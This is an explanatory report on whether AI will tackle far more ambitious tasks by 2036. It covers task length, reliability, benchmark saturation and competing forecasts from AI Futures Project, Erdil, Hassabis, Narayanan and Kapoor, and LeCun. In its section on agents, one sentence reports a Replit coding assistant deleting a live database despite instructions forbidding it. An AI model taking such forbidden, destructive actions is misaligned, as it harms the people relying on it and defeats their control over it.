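# Will AI solve much more ambitious tasks within the next decade?

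## What it means for AI tasks to become more ambitious

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise have to do by thinking, looking, listening or talking. Researchers have long measured its progress by the hardest tasks it can do. In 2016, the task that drew the most attention was the board game Go. That March, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Guinness World Records' *First AI to beat a 9-dan professional Go player* lists the match as the first time a program beat a player of the highest rank. Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, and Google DeepMind says the victory came a decade earlier than experts had thought possible. Before the match, Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that two specialists in game-playing programs still expected Lee to win.

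On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

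The forecast is that another change of this kind will happen between December 2026 and December 2036, and AI will be able to solve much more ambitious tasks than it can now. This is too vague to test, because "ambitious" can mean at least six different things and people use "solve" for anything from one lucky success to a service that never fails.

### The dimensions of ambition

The easiest way to see a task become more ambitious is in its length. Translating one page of a machine manual takes the same skill as translating all 600, but in the longer job the terms have to stay consistent and an early mistake can spread to later pages. If a system gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time and can't fix its mistakes, it gets the whole job right only 37% of the time. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person.

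A task's difficulty depends on how skilled a person would have to be to do it equally well. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), a list the research group AI Impacts drew up for a survey of experts, includes translating about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. Translating the same page as well as the best professional translator would be more difficult, but the task would otherwise be the same.

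Novelty is harder to isolate. The AI Impacts list includes the Putnam competition, a student mathematics contest whose questions all have known solutions. A system's training text may include one of these questions or a close variant, but it cannot include the answer to an equally hard question that nobody has yet solved.

Tasks also become more ambitious as their goals become more open. "Prove this theorem" is a closed task, while "find a theorem worth proving, and prove it" is an open one, even if both produce the same theorem. Openness matters because it usually determines whether anyone can mark the result. In a checkable task, a computer can quickly mark the result right or wrong. In a judgment task, such as choosing a research direction, people may dispute the success or learn of it only years later. Models are still clearly weaker at judgment tasks. The evaluation group METR had models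 design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Physical demands can make a task harder for a machine even when they seem minor to people. Assembling a LEGO set on a table with robot hands, for example, looks only slightly harder than assembling the same set on a screen, but for a machine the difference is large. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) explains it by arguing that the human brain is much more efficient at sensing and moving than at scientific reasoning, so machines have less to catch up with in reasoning.

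Finally, a task can become more ambitious by requiring greater reliability, such as handling 9,999 out of 10,000 refund requests correctly instead of 90 out of 100, even though the individual requests are no harder.

These dimensions can vary independently. The Riemann proof was extremely difficult and novel, but Riemann had set the goal in 1859, the work wasn't physical, and one success was enough. Another entry on the AI Impacts list is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. This takes minutes and requires no new ideas or rare talent, but it is physical work that has to be done consistently over thousands of shirts. Progress on the proof is therefore poor evidence of progress on folding laundry.

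### Solving a task once, reliably, and for everyone

For a forecast, a task is solvable when an AI system completes it at a stated success rate and with a stated amount of human help. For example, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account of how he worked with Claude. He guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a more promising one, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

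Suppose a system's success rate is 50% and its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once 97% of the time, but all five times only 3% of the time. The first figure matters when a checker can discard the failures, as with a proof, and the second matters when every attempt reaches a customer. Even a system with a 90% success rate will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of task length, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

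Two quite different systems can also average 50%. One might solve the same half of the tasks every time, so that a user soon learns which half, while the other has an even chance on every task at each attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a score for consistency. If p is the share of runs in which a system succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². That gives 1 for a system that always or never succeeds, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, one of general research on the web and one of simulated customer service for an airline. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability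 rose only slightly, although the newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their own chances more realistically. Because the study covers only two sets of tasks, and gains on the customer service set were moderate, it is better treated as a reason not to infer reliability from ability than as proof of a general law.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate may be useful in an assistant, whose output a person reviews, but unacceptable in a system that replaces that person. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

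Wide use is a further step. Erdil cites a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that only 23% of the work tasks computer vision could in principle take over would be worth automating at the prices of the time. A firm may keep its staff on a task that AI can do because the system costs too much, or because nobody has settled who pays for its errors. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot do a task.

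The tasks that make headlines are also a poor guide to usefulness. Go suited the methods of 2016 unusually well because a computer can play a whole game without touching the outside world, and the final board settles who won. AI Impacts estimates that AlphaGo played probably a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee's lifetime. Few jobs can be practised this way. Researchers hoped at the time that the methods would carry over to disease analysis and computerized dialogue, but when computers did learn to hold a conversation, a different method deserved most of the credit. The AI Impacts list also included telephone banking tasks, such as ordering a replacement card, done without annoying customers more than a human operator would. That would not make headlines, but it is worth a great deal to a bank. Some of the abilities that later mattered most received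 little attention at the time. Erdil found that a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

### How current systems learn and act

The method behind conversational AI, and most of the AI in the news since, starts with predicting text. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of text, have it estimate at each point which word or fragment of a word comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. To predict well, the model has to learn more than grammar, because the next line of a calculation depends on the arithmetic and the last page of a detective story depends on who committed the crime.

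Training a model only to predict text produces a system that continues documents, which is not quite the same as one that does jobs. So developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the result is scored, and further adjustments make high-scoring behavior more frequent. The score may come from a person or another model, but it is easiest to obtain and most trustworthy when a computer can calculate it by running code against tests or putting a proof through a checker. This is why progress has been so uneven. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

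An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The model receives a goal and writes out an action, such as opening a web page or running a piece of code. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop repeats until the model stops or someone stops it. The same loop works when the model controls a robot instead of a browser. An agent can take on far longer tasks than a model that only answers questions, but it can also do far more damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

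### Benchmarks and the missing unit

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. As models improve, the leading scores cluster near the top, and the benchmark no longer shows which model is better. This is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures it with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty.

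The study treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, so that size alone does not determine the result. If the first- and fifth-ranked models score 92% and 90% on it, the saturation index is about 0.78, which the study classes as highly saturated. If they score 92% and 80%, the index is about 0.002. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

A test can become saturated before models master the skill it measures. The saturation index can be high when all the leading models are stuck at 40%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The test may also be faulty. In the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, and a perfect agent would have lost marks on some of them. Near the top of a test, small differences in score also produce large differences in the estimate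 of a model's ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, on METR's nearly saturated set of software tasks, the best estimate of the task length one model could handle half the time was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Even a flawless test on which no model could reach the maximum score would have a deeper problem, which is that benchmark scores have no natural unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but a rise from 10% to 20% on a mathematics test may not be the same gain in mathematical ability as a rise from 80% to 90%, because the size of the step depends on which questions are on the test. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The scores support a somewhat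 fallible ranking of models, but not claims about how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up.

Combining many benchmarks eases the trouble with saturation but leaves this one in place. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale from the research group Epoch AI, rests on the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α set to 1, a model that moves from one unit below the benchmark's difficulty to level with it goes from 27% to 50%. A model that moves from two units above to three goes from 88% to 95%. The formula counts a gain of 23 points and a gain of 7 points as the same step in capability. That may be a sensible convention, but it comes from the shape of the curve, and Lewis's objection is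 that other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently. Human working hours are a real unit, but of human effort: nothing guarantees that going from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes the same improvement in a model as going from 100 hours to 101, or to 200.

### Three versions of the forecast

No scale can make "three times as ambitious" meaningful, so we have to forecast which kinds of task AI will solve by December 2036. The forecast has a weak, a middle and a strong version.

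| Version | What AI solves by December 2036 | Success rate | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | In at least one domain, tasks much longer, harder, more novel or more open than any it could solve in December 2026 | Once is enough | Experts may guide the work |
| Middle | Most kinds of computer-based work, including open-ended projects that would take a skilled person months | About 80% | A person sets the aim and reviews the result |
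| Strong | The same, plus most physical work | Near-complete: failures no more frequent than among careful professionals, and rarer where lives depend on it | None in the ordinary run of work |

An AI that invented a new branch of mathematics and used it to settle a family of open problems would satisfy the weak version. The middle version requires systems that can develop a video game from first idea to release, or carry out the yearly audit of a large company, and do comparably well across most other office work. The strong version also requires machines that can rewire an old house or cover a night shift on a hospital ward without supervision. The 80% threshold is a convention that marks roughly where handing over a project and checking it afterwards becomes better than doing it oneself, though for some work the true point is higher.

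Each version includes the one before it, but evidence for one version gives less support to the next. More proofs like the one from November 2026 would go a long way towards establishing the weak version, but the middle version would remain open as long as people still had to choose the problems. All three versions concern what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Even if the strong version came true in 2036, people might still wire most houses by hand because robots cost more than electricians.

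## The case for rapid growth in ambition

People who expect AI to take on much more ambitious tasks by 2036 usually make four claims. AI's abilities have improved steadily for years. Researchers know what has driven this progress, and the same factors still drive it. More of the same progress would let AI do the tasks it can't do yet. And AI has begun to do part of the research that improves AI, which should speed up progress.

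Steady trends with known causes are, by themselves, reason to expect only better versions of today's systems. The prediction that AI will do new kinds of tasks also assumes that the same trends will make those tasks possible. Forecasts of dramatic change within a year or two depend mostly on AI speeding up its own research.

### Trends and their drivers

The length of software tasks that models complete half the time has kept doubling, and AI revenue has also grown steeply. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. Six more years at that rate would bring it to about $100 trillion a year, close to the current output of the world economy. Either revenue growth slows well before then or the economy becomes unrecognizable,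 and many people who expect rapid growth in what AI can do take the second possibility seriously. The group gives this calculation some weight, but it warns that "revenue trends change all the time" and prefers to extrapolate from measures of what AI can do.

Extending a trend is safer when its causes are clear. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four. Two are the training stages described above, text prediction and reinforcement learning. The third is test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. The fourth is agent scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of a long job. In March 2025 Todd predicted that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, and the figures Todd gave then for a continuation of the trend proved too low. Having four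 drivers strengthens the case, since progress can continue when one of them weakens. But all four need computing power, so a shortage would weaken them all at once.

### Judging the future by the present

Trends are little help in predicting when AI will do a task that every system still fails at. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, argues that most forecasters go wrong on such tasks because they look at what AI can already do, imagine it cheaper and better, and add a few neighbouring tasks. Erdil accepts that this method often works for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI already does passably, but argues that it gives dates that are far too late for tasks AI can't do at all.

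The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index helps explain why benchmark scores can rise slowly at first and then quickly, even when capability grows at a constant rate. With the slope parameter α set to 1, a model four units of capability below a benchmark's difficulty scores 2%. If each new generation gains two units, the next three score 12%, 50% and 88%. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted 22% and 32% for the last two.

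Erdil also argues from history. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could do only what a programmer could reduce to rules. Later in the decade, when the best systems were good at classifying and predicting, many people came to see AI as a way to make predictions cheaply. Each account fitted the systems of its day, but new methods then overturned it. Erdil thinks people who now reason about "generative AI" are repeating the mistake, and expects AI to change as much in the ten years after 2025 as it did from 2016 to 2025.

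Frey and Osborne did slightly better than this suggests. They also expected computers to do best at tasks where success is easy to measure, and that has largely held. They did not foresee the reason, which is that such tasks suit reinforcement learning. Present abilities can therefore help predict which tasks computers will be able to do next, even when the theory built on those abilities is wrong.

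### What Acemoglu's estimate leaves out

Erdil argues mainly against a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which put the gain in economic output from AI at about 0.7% over ten years. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), puts the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) at no more than 0.66%. Acemoglu calculates the gain to the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks.

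The estimate needs three inputs:

- **Exposure.** Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
- **Worthwhile automation.** Of the tasks open to AI, 23% would repay the cost of automating them. This figure comes from the study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. It reduces the affected share to 4.6%.
- **Saving.** AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by about 30%. Labour is roughly half of their total cost, so the total saving is 15%.

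Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%. (Erdil converts the saving into a productivity gain of 17.6%, and so arrives at 0.8%.)

The inputs fix at the start of the ten years which tasks AI will do. Exposure reflects what people in 2023 thought language models could help with. The share worth automating reflects the prices and systems of about 2024, and the saving applies only to tasks that pass both tests. If AI learned in 2030 to run a laboratory or manage a building project, the estimate would not change, because those tasks were never in the 20% counted as exposed. If AI instead came to affect 60% of tasks and 80% of these were worth automating, the same 15% saving would produce a gain of 7.2%, about ten times the original estimate. The 60% and 80% are invented, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the range of tasks chosen at the start.

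Erdil calls the original figure reasonable for a technology one could describe as "LLMs (large language models), but better". This is a convincing criticism of anyone who uses the 0.7% to forecast AI's abilities. It is less convincing against the figure as a forecast of output, which also depends on how fast firms adopt AI. Even if AI became able to do most office work within a decade, output could rise by only 0.7% in that time if few offices used it.

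### The brain as proof of possibility

For tasks that no AI can do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which can do them all. A machine with the brain's resources and an equally good way of learning should be able to do any cognitive task a person can. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in the first thirty years of life, which is about a billion seconds. Developers can already supply that much computation and, for most tasks, as much data as a person takes in. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. That algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which limits the algorithm to well under 100 megabytes.

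Nobody knows how much computing it would take to find such an algorithm. Evolution found one, and physical limits suggest that its whole search took fewer than 10^45 operations. Erdil estimates that AI developers have used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far. The calculation treats each tenfold increase from there to 10^45 as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 such increases, and Erdil expects three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Halving this to allow for errors in the reasoning leaves 10%. Erdil considers the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

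The percentage is uncertain because spreading the odds evenly reflects ignorance, and the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^38 operations, the same three steps would give 38%. The argument better supports the claim that no known barrier prevents AI from progressing to the remaining cognitive tasks. It also implies, in line with Moravec's paradox, that AI should catch up with people in scientific reasoning before it does in seeing and moving. Erdil wrote this in March 2025, 20 months before the Riemann proof, when some economists still thought that jobs requiring scientific skill were protected from automation.

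### The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that is the AI Futures Project's best-known work, opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The group has since published regular forecasts for narrower milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dealt with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

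At first the group estimated such dates from the length of coding task that models could finish, but by August it had lost some confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew how long a task a model would have to finish to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1 and measure how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5, and three successive doublings would bring them to 2, 3 and then 5 times their unaided speed.

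Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, then brought the dates forward sharply. They forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.
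- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The authors put the chance of this before 2028 at 35–65%.

The SAR forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Its authors were most influenced by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, their model had given a less than 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They then projected the new evidence forward in several ways.

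| What Lifland and colleagues extend | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
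| Their full model, keeping only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The five dates agree well, but they are not independent. Much of the evidence comes from one company over about a year, so if the speed-up at Anthropic is smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates move later. The February date is weaker still, because it comes from running the full model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs that match the new estimate. Those runs are rare, and the model had just failed to predict that estimate. When the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later. The forecasters call their analysis of the model's failure "highly preliminary".

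Outsiders can't fully check the underlying estimate either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access to internal data but redacted some of the most important findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.) Mowshowitz shares the general outlook of Lifland and colleagues but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he adds that, without a slowdown, it would be surprising "but not shocking" if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

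### What company leaders expect

The most recent forecast from the head of a leading laboratory came in October 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Wall Street Journal that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. By AGI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." In June he had estimated three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), so the latest date in his range moved from about mid-2031 to late 2029 in four months.

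程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis regards the race for higher scores on fixed benchmarks as the tuning of narrow skills, and wants to see original thought. His case for rapid growth therefore does not rest on extrapolating test scores. He proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In this report's terms, passing that test would require novelty and openness, the dimensions about which benchmarks reveal least.

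The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI are older. According to Kanchwala, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in another two or three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. In the same month, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", without giving a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the heads of all three companies expected AGI within five years.

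Anthropic has since reported that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and "over 30,000 per day" by September (quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). This twelvefold rise clearly overstates the company's progress. The changes may be smaller or matter less, and METR estimates a factor of two for the company's overall pace.

All these people have money at stake. Forecasting a short timeline helps a company raise capital, recruit staff and win customers. Hassabis also runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues have no AI model to sell, but they are campaigning for a pause in frontier development, and a forecast of 2027 makes their case more urgent.

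A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a stake in it, and Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of results gives a rough idea of how much to discount such forecasts. Developments that company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If AGI likewise took one to three times as long as the two to three years Hassabis forecast, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035, still within the next decade. However, a pattern seen over months may not hold over years, and progress was unusually fast during the 18 months Todd examined.

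### Which version of the forecast this supports

Most of these predictions concern work done on a computer, even when their wording is broader.

| Forecast | Tasks it covers | Version it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: SAR, probably in 2027 | AI research | Weak, and part of the middle |
| Lifland and colleagues: TED-AI, 35–65% before 2028 | All white-collar work | Middle |
| Hassabis, in Kanchwala: AGI by about 2028 or 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Middle |
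| Amodei, in Kanchwala: by January 2028 | Nearly all tasks | Strong if taken literally, otherwise middle |
| Erdil: human-level AI by 2030, 10% or more | Any cognitive task, with physical skills coming later | Middle |

This strongly supports the weak version, since an AI that could replace a company's researchers would have to choose its own problems and pursue them for months. But the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is a little less demanding than it sounds, because it compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could prefer the AI to people working without it and still get better results by keeping some people to direct it.

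The middle version depends critically on the step from AI research to all other office work. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but points out that METR's report covers only that speedup. Faster AI research gives people no reason to change their minds if they think AI will struggle to gather data in other fields or to learn work whose quality is hard to judge. Lifland and colleagues treat the step as one more research problem, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would solve quickly. They may be right, but their new evidence doesn't address this.

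The strong version has the least support. None of the probabilities above is for physical work. People usually argue for it indirectly, on the grounds that once AI can do research, it can work on robots as well as on anything else. Hassabis's slogan for this is "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." Mowshowitz is more cautious and lists two separate questions, how long until AI has an ability and how long until it affects the physical world.

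### What would count against it

Some proponents of this view have made testable predictions. Todd's would fail if one of the four drivers stopped working before 2029. Lifland and colleagues' prediction for 2027 would be wrong if leading companies still depended on their human researchers in January 2028. Erdil's estimate is much harder to refute, because he gives human-level AI a 10% or 20% chance of arriving by 2030, which means it probably won't.

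The AI Futures Project has also published evidence against its own forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. They expected growth in computing power for training and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress too unless AI's own contribution made up the difference. If growth in these inputs slows and AI's abilities also improve more slowly, that would be a fairly clear sign that AI is not contributing as much to AI research as the short forecasts require.

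Mowshowitz concedes that "some bottlenecks could be hit" and that observations of past progress are noisy. With exponential growth, a small error in the measured rate can shift a predicted date by years. A deliberate pause would also make the forecasts harder to judge. If governments or companies held back development in 2027 and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared, the forecast's condition would not have been met, and the absence would be little evidence about whether AI could have reached that level.

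## The case for slow, uneven or stalled growth

People who doubt the forecast mostly hold one of two views. The first is that AI will keep improving quickly at tasks whose answers can be checked and more slowly at tasks that require judgment, and will take decades to change most workplaces. The second is that present methods are approaching a limit that only different methods will overcome. A result can refute one view without refuting the other. The Riemann proof, for example, is strong evidence against the idea that language models only rearrange what people have already written, but it fits well with the idea that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

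### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the first view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Many people have misunderstood the title. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution and adds, "We're not AI skeptics." They object to the picture of AI as a separate species that could transform society by intelligence alone.

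Their argument divides technological change into stages. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals make simple apps with an AI code editor, and later adaptation, when people reorganize their work and habits around what the technology allows.

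Businesses can take a generation to adapt to a new technology. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts the economist Paul David's example of the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one giant shaft drove all the machines. Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only when owners gave each workstation its own motor and redesigned the building, and learning how to do this took years of trial and error.

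This history is about how fast people adopt a technology, and the forecast is about what AI can do, so someone could accept all of the history and still expect the middle version to come true by 2036. On ability, Narayanan and Kapoor are now closer to the AI Futures Project than their reputation suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They differ from the project over which capabilities will do so, because they see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks".

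Kapoor and colleagues' most direct evidence is a trial in which leading AI agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote it up. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This was a first trial, from July 2026 or earlier, and the team plans to repeat it with better models. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was moving about twice as fast as before, because an agent can save a researcher weeks of coding without being able to produce a good paper alone.

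Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that reliability lags behind ability has held up. Both worked on a study by Rabanser and colleagues that found newer models only slightly more reliable than older ones. They suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Kapoor and Narayanan have conceded more about how long AI agents can work on a task. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The two replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that the agents might have copied one of the many student operating systems online. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

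Narayanan also says in the keynote that the whole framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would therefore not refute it. Narayanan makes one claim that is easier to disprove, that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim would be wrong if AI replaced the researchers at leading companies in 2027 and most other office workers within months.

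### Slow feedback from real work

AI could remain better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones because progress through reinforcement learning depends on how many reliable scores developers can get. If a program could mark a coding attempt in one minute, a thousand machines would produce 1.44 million scores a day. But if the task were to launch a product, and each launch took six months to judge, a thousand companies letting an AI try would produce only 2,000 scores a year. Each failure would cost a company money, and some scores would be misleading, because a good launch can fail when a competitor cuts its prices.

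Training on long tasks also gives a model less feedback for each step it takes. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained in autumn 2025 that reinforcement learning judges thousands of steps by whether the final answer was right. "You're sucking supervision through a straw," Understanding AI quotes him as saying. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the task took. A person who fails can usually look back and find the step that went wrong. Karpathy thought AI would need one major change to its algorithms to do the same, and then "three or four or five more". He still called the problem tractable and spoke of a "decade of agents", which would end at about the same time as the forecast period.

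Medicine has some of the slowest feedback. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but criticize people who end their analysis there, since regulators could change how trials work and researchers might move some testing into computer simulations. The delay therefore depends partly on policy.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks developers can solve the problem simply by paying enough people to be recorded at work and training the next model on the recordings. This should work well where competent people do much the same thing each time, as in processing an insurance claim. It should work less well where the skill lies in choosing, because a recording of an editor turning down a manuscript doesn't show how the book would have sold.

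A better reply follows from Erdil's argument about the brain. People learn to run projects from a few dozen examples, many of them ambiguous, so slow feedback doesn't make it impossible to learn judgment, though it is a barrier to methods that need millions of attempts. The first view therefore limits the middle version less if developers find methods that learn from far fewer attempts. Erdil was not especially confident about the timing. In 2025 he put the chance of AI fully automating remote work within ten years at around 30%, in a prediction recorded by jessicata, who grades AI forecasts every year on the forum LessWrong.

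### LeCun on learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI because text leaves out most of what people know about the world. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes pass on roughly two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes, which is similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But the child's data shows how objects fall, roll, break and block one another, most of which people never write down.

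LeCun wants AI to learn such things by watching. His proposed system first compresses a scene into an abstract description, then uses what he calls a world model to predict how that description will change. It doesn't try to predict every pixel of a video, because details such as how each leaf on a tree will move are unpredictable. The system could use its predictions to compare possible actions before taking one.

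He has also argued that long outputs are bound to go wrong, because if each step has a chance e of a fatal error, the chance of completing n steps is only (1 − e)^n. The formula assumes that the model can't recover from an error. With one fatal error per million lines, the chance of finishing the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have been about one in 24 million. The model could finish the proof because the Lean checker exposed errors and let it try again, so the argument now applies mainly to work without such a checker.

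LeCun's more specific predictions have a mixed record. In 2022, he said that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. In January 2025, he predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. That period ends in January 2030, but as of December 2026 language models are still at the center of the leading systems.

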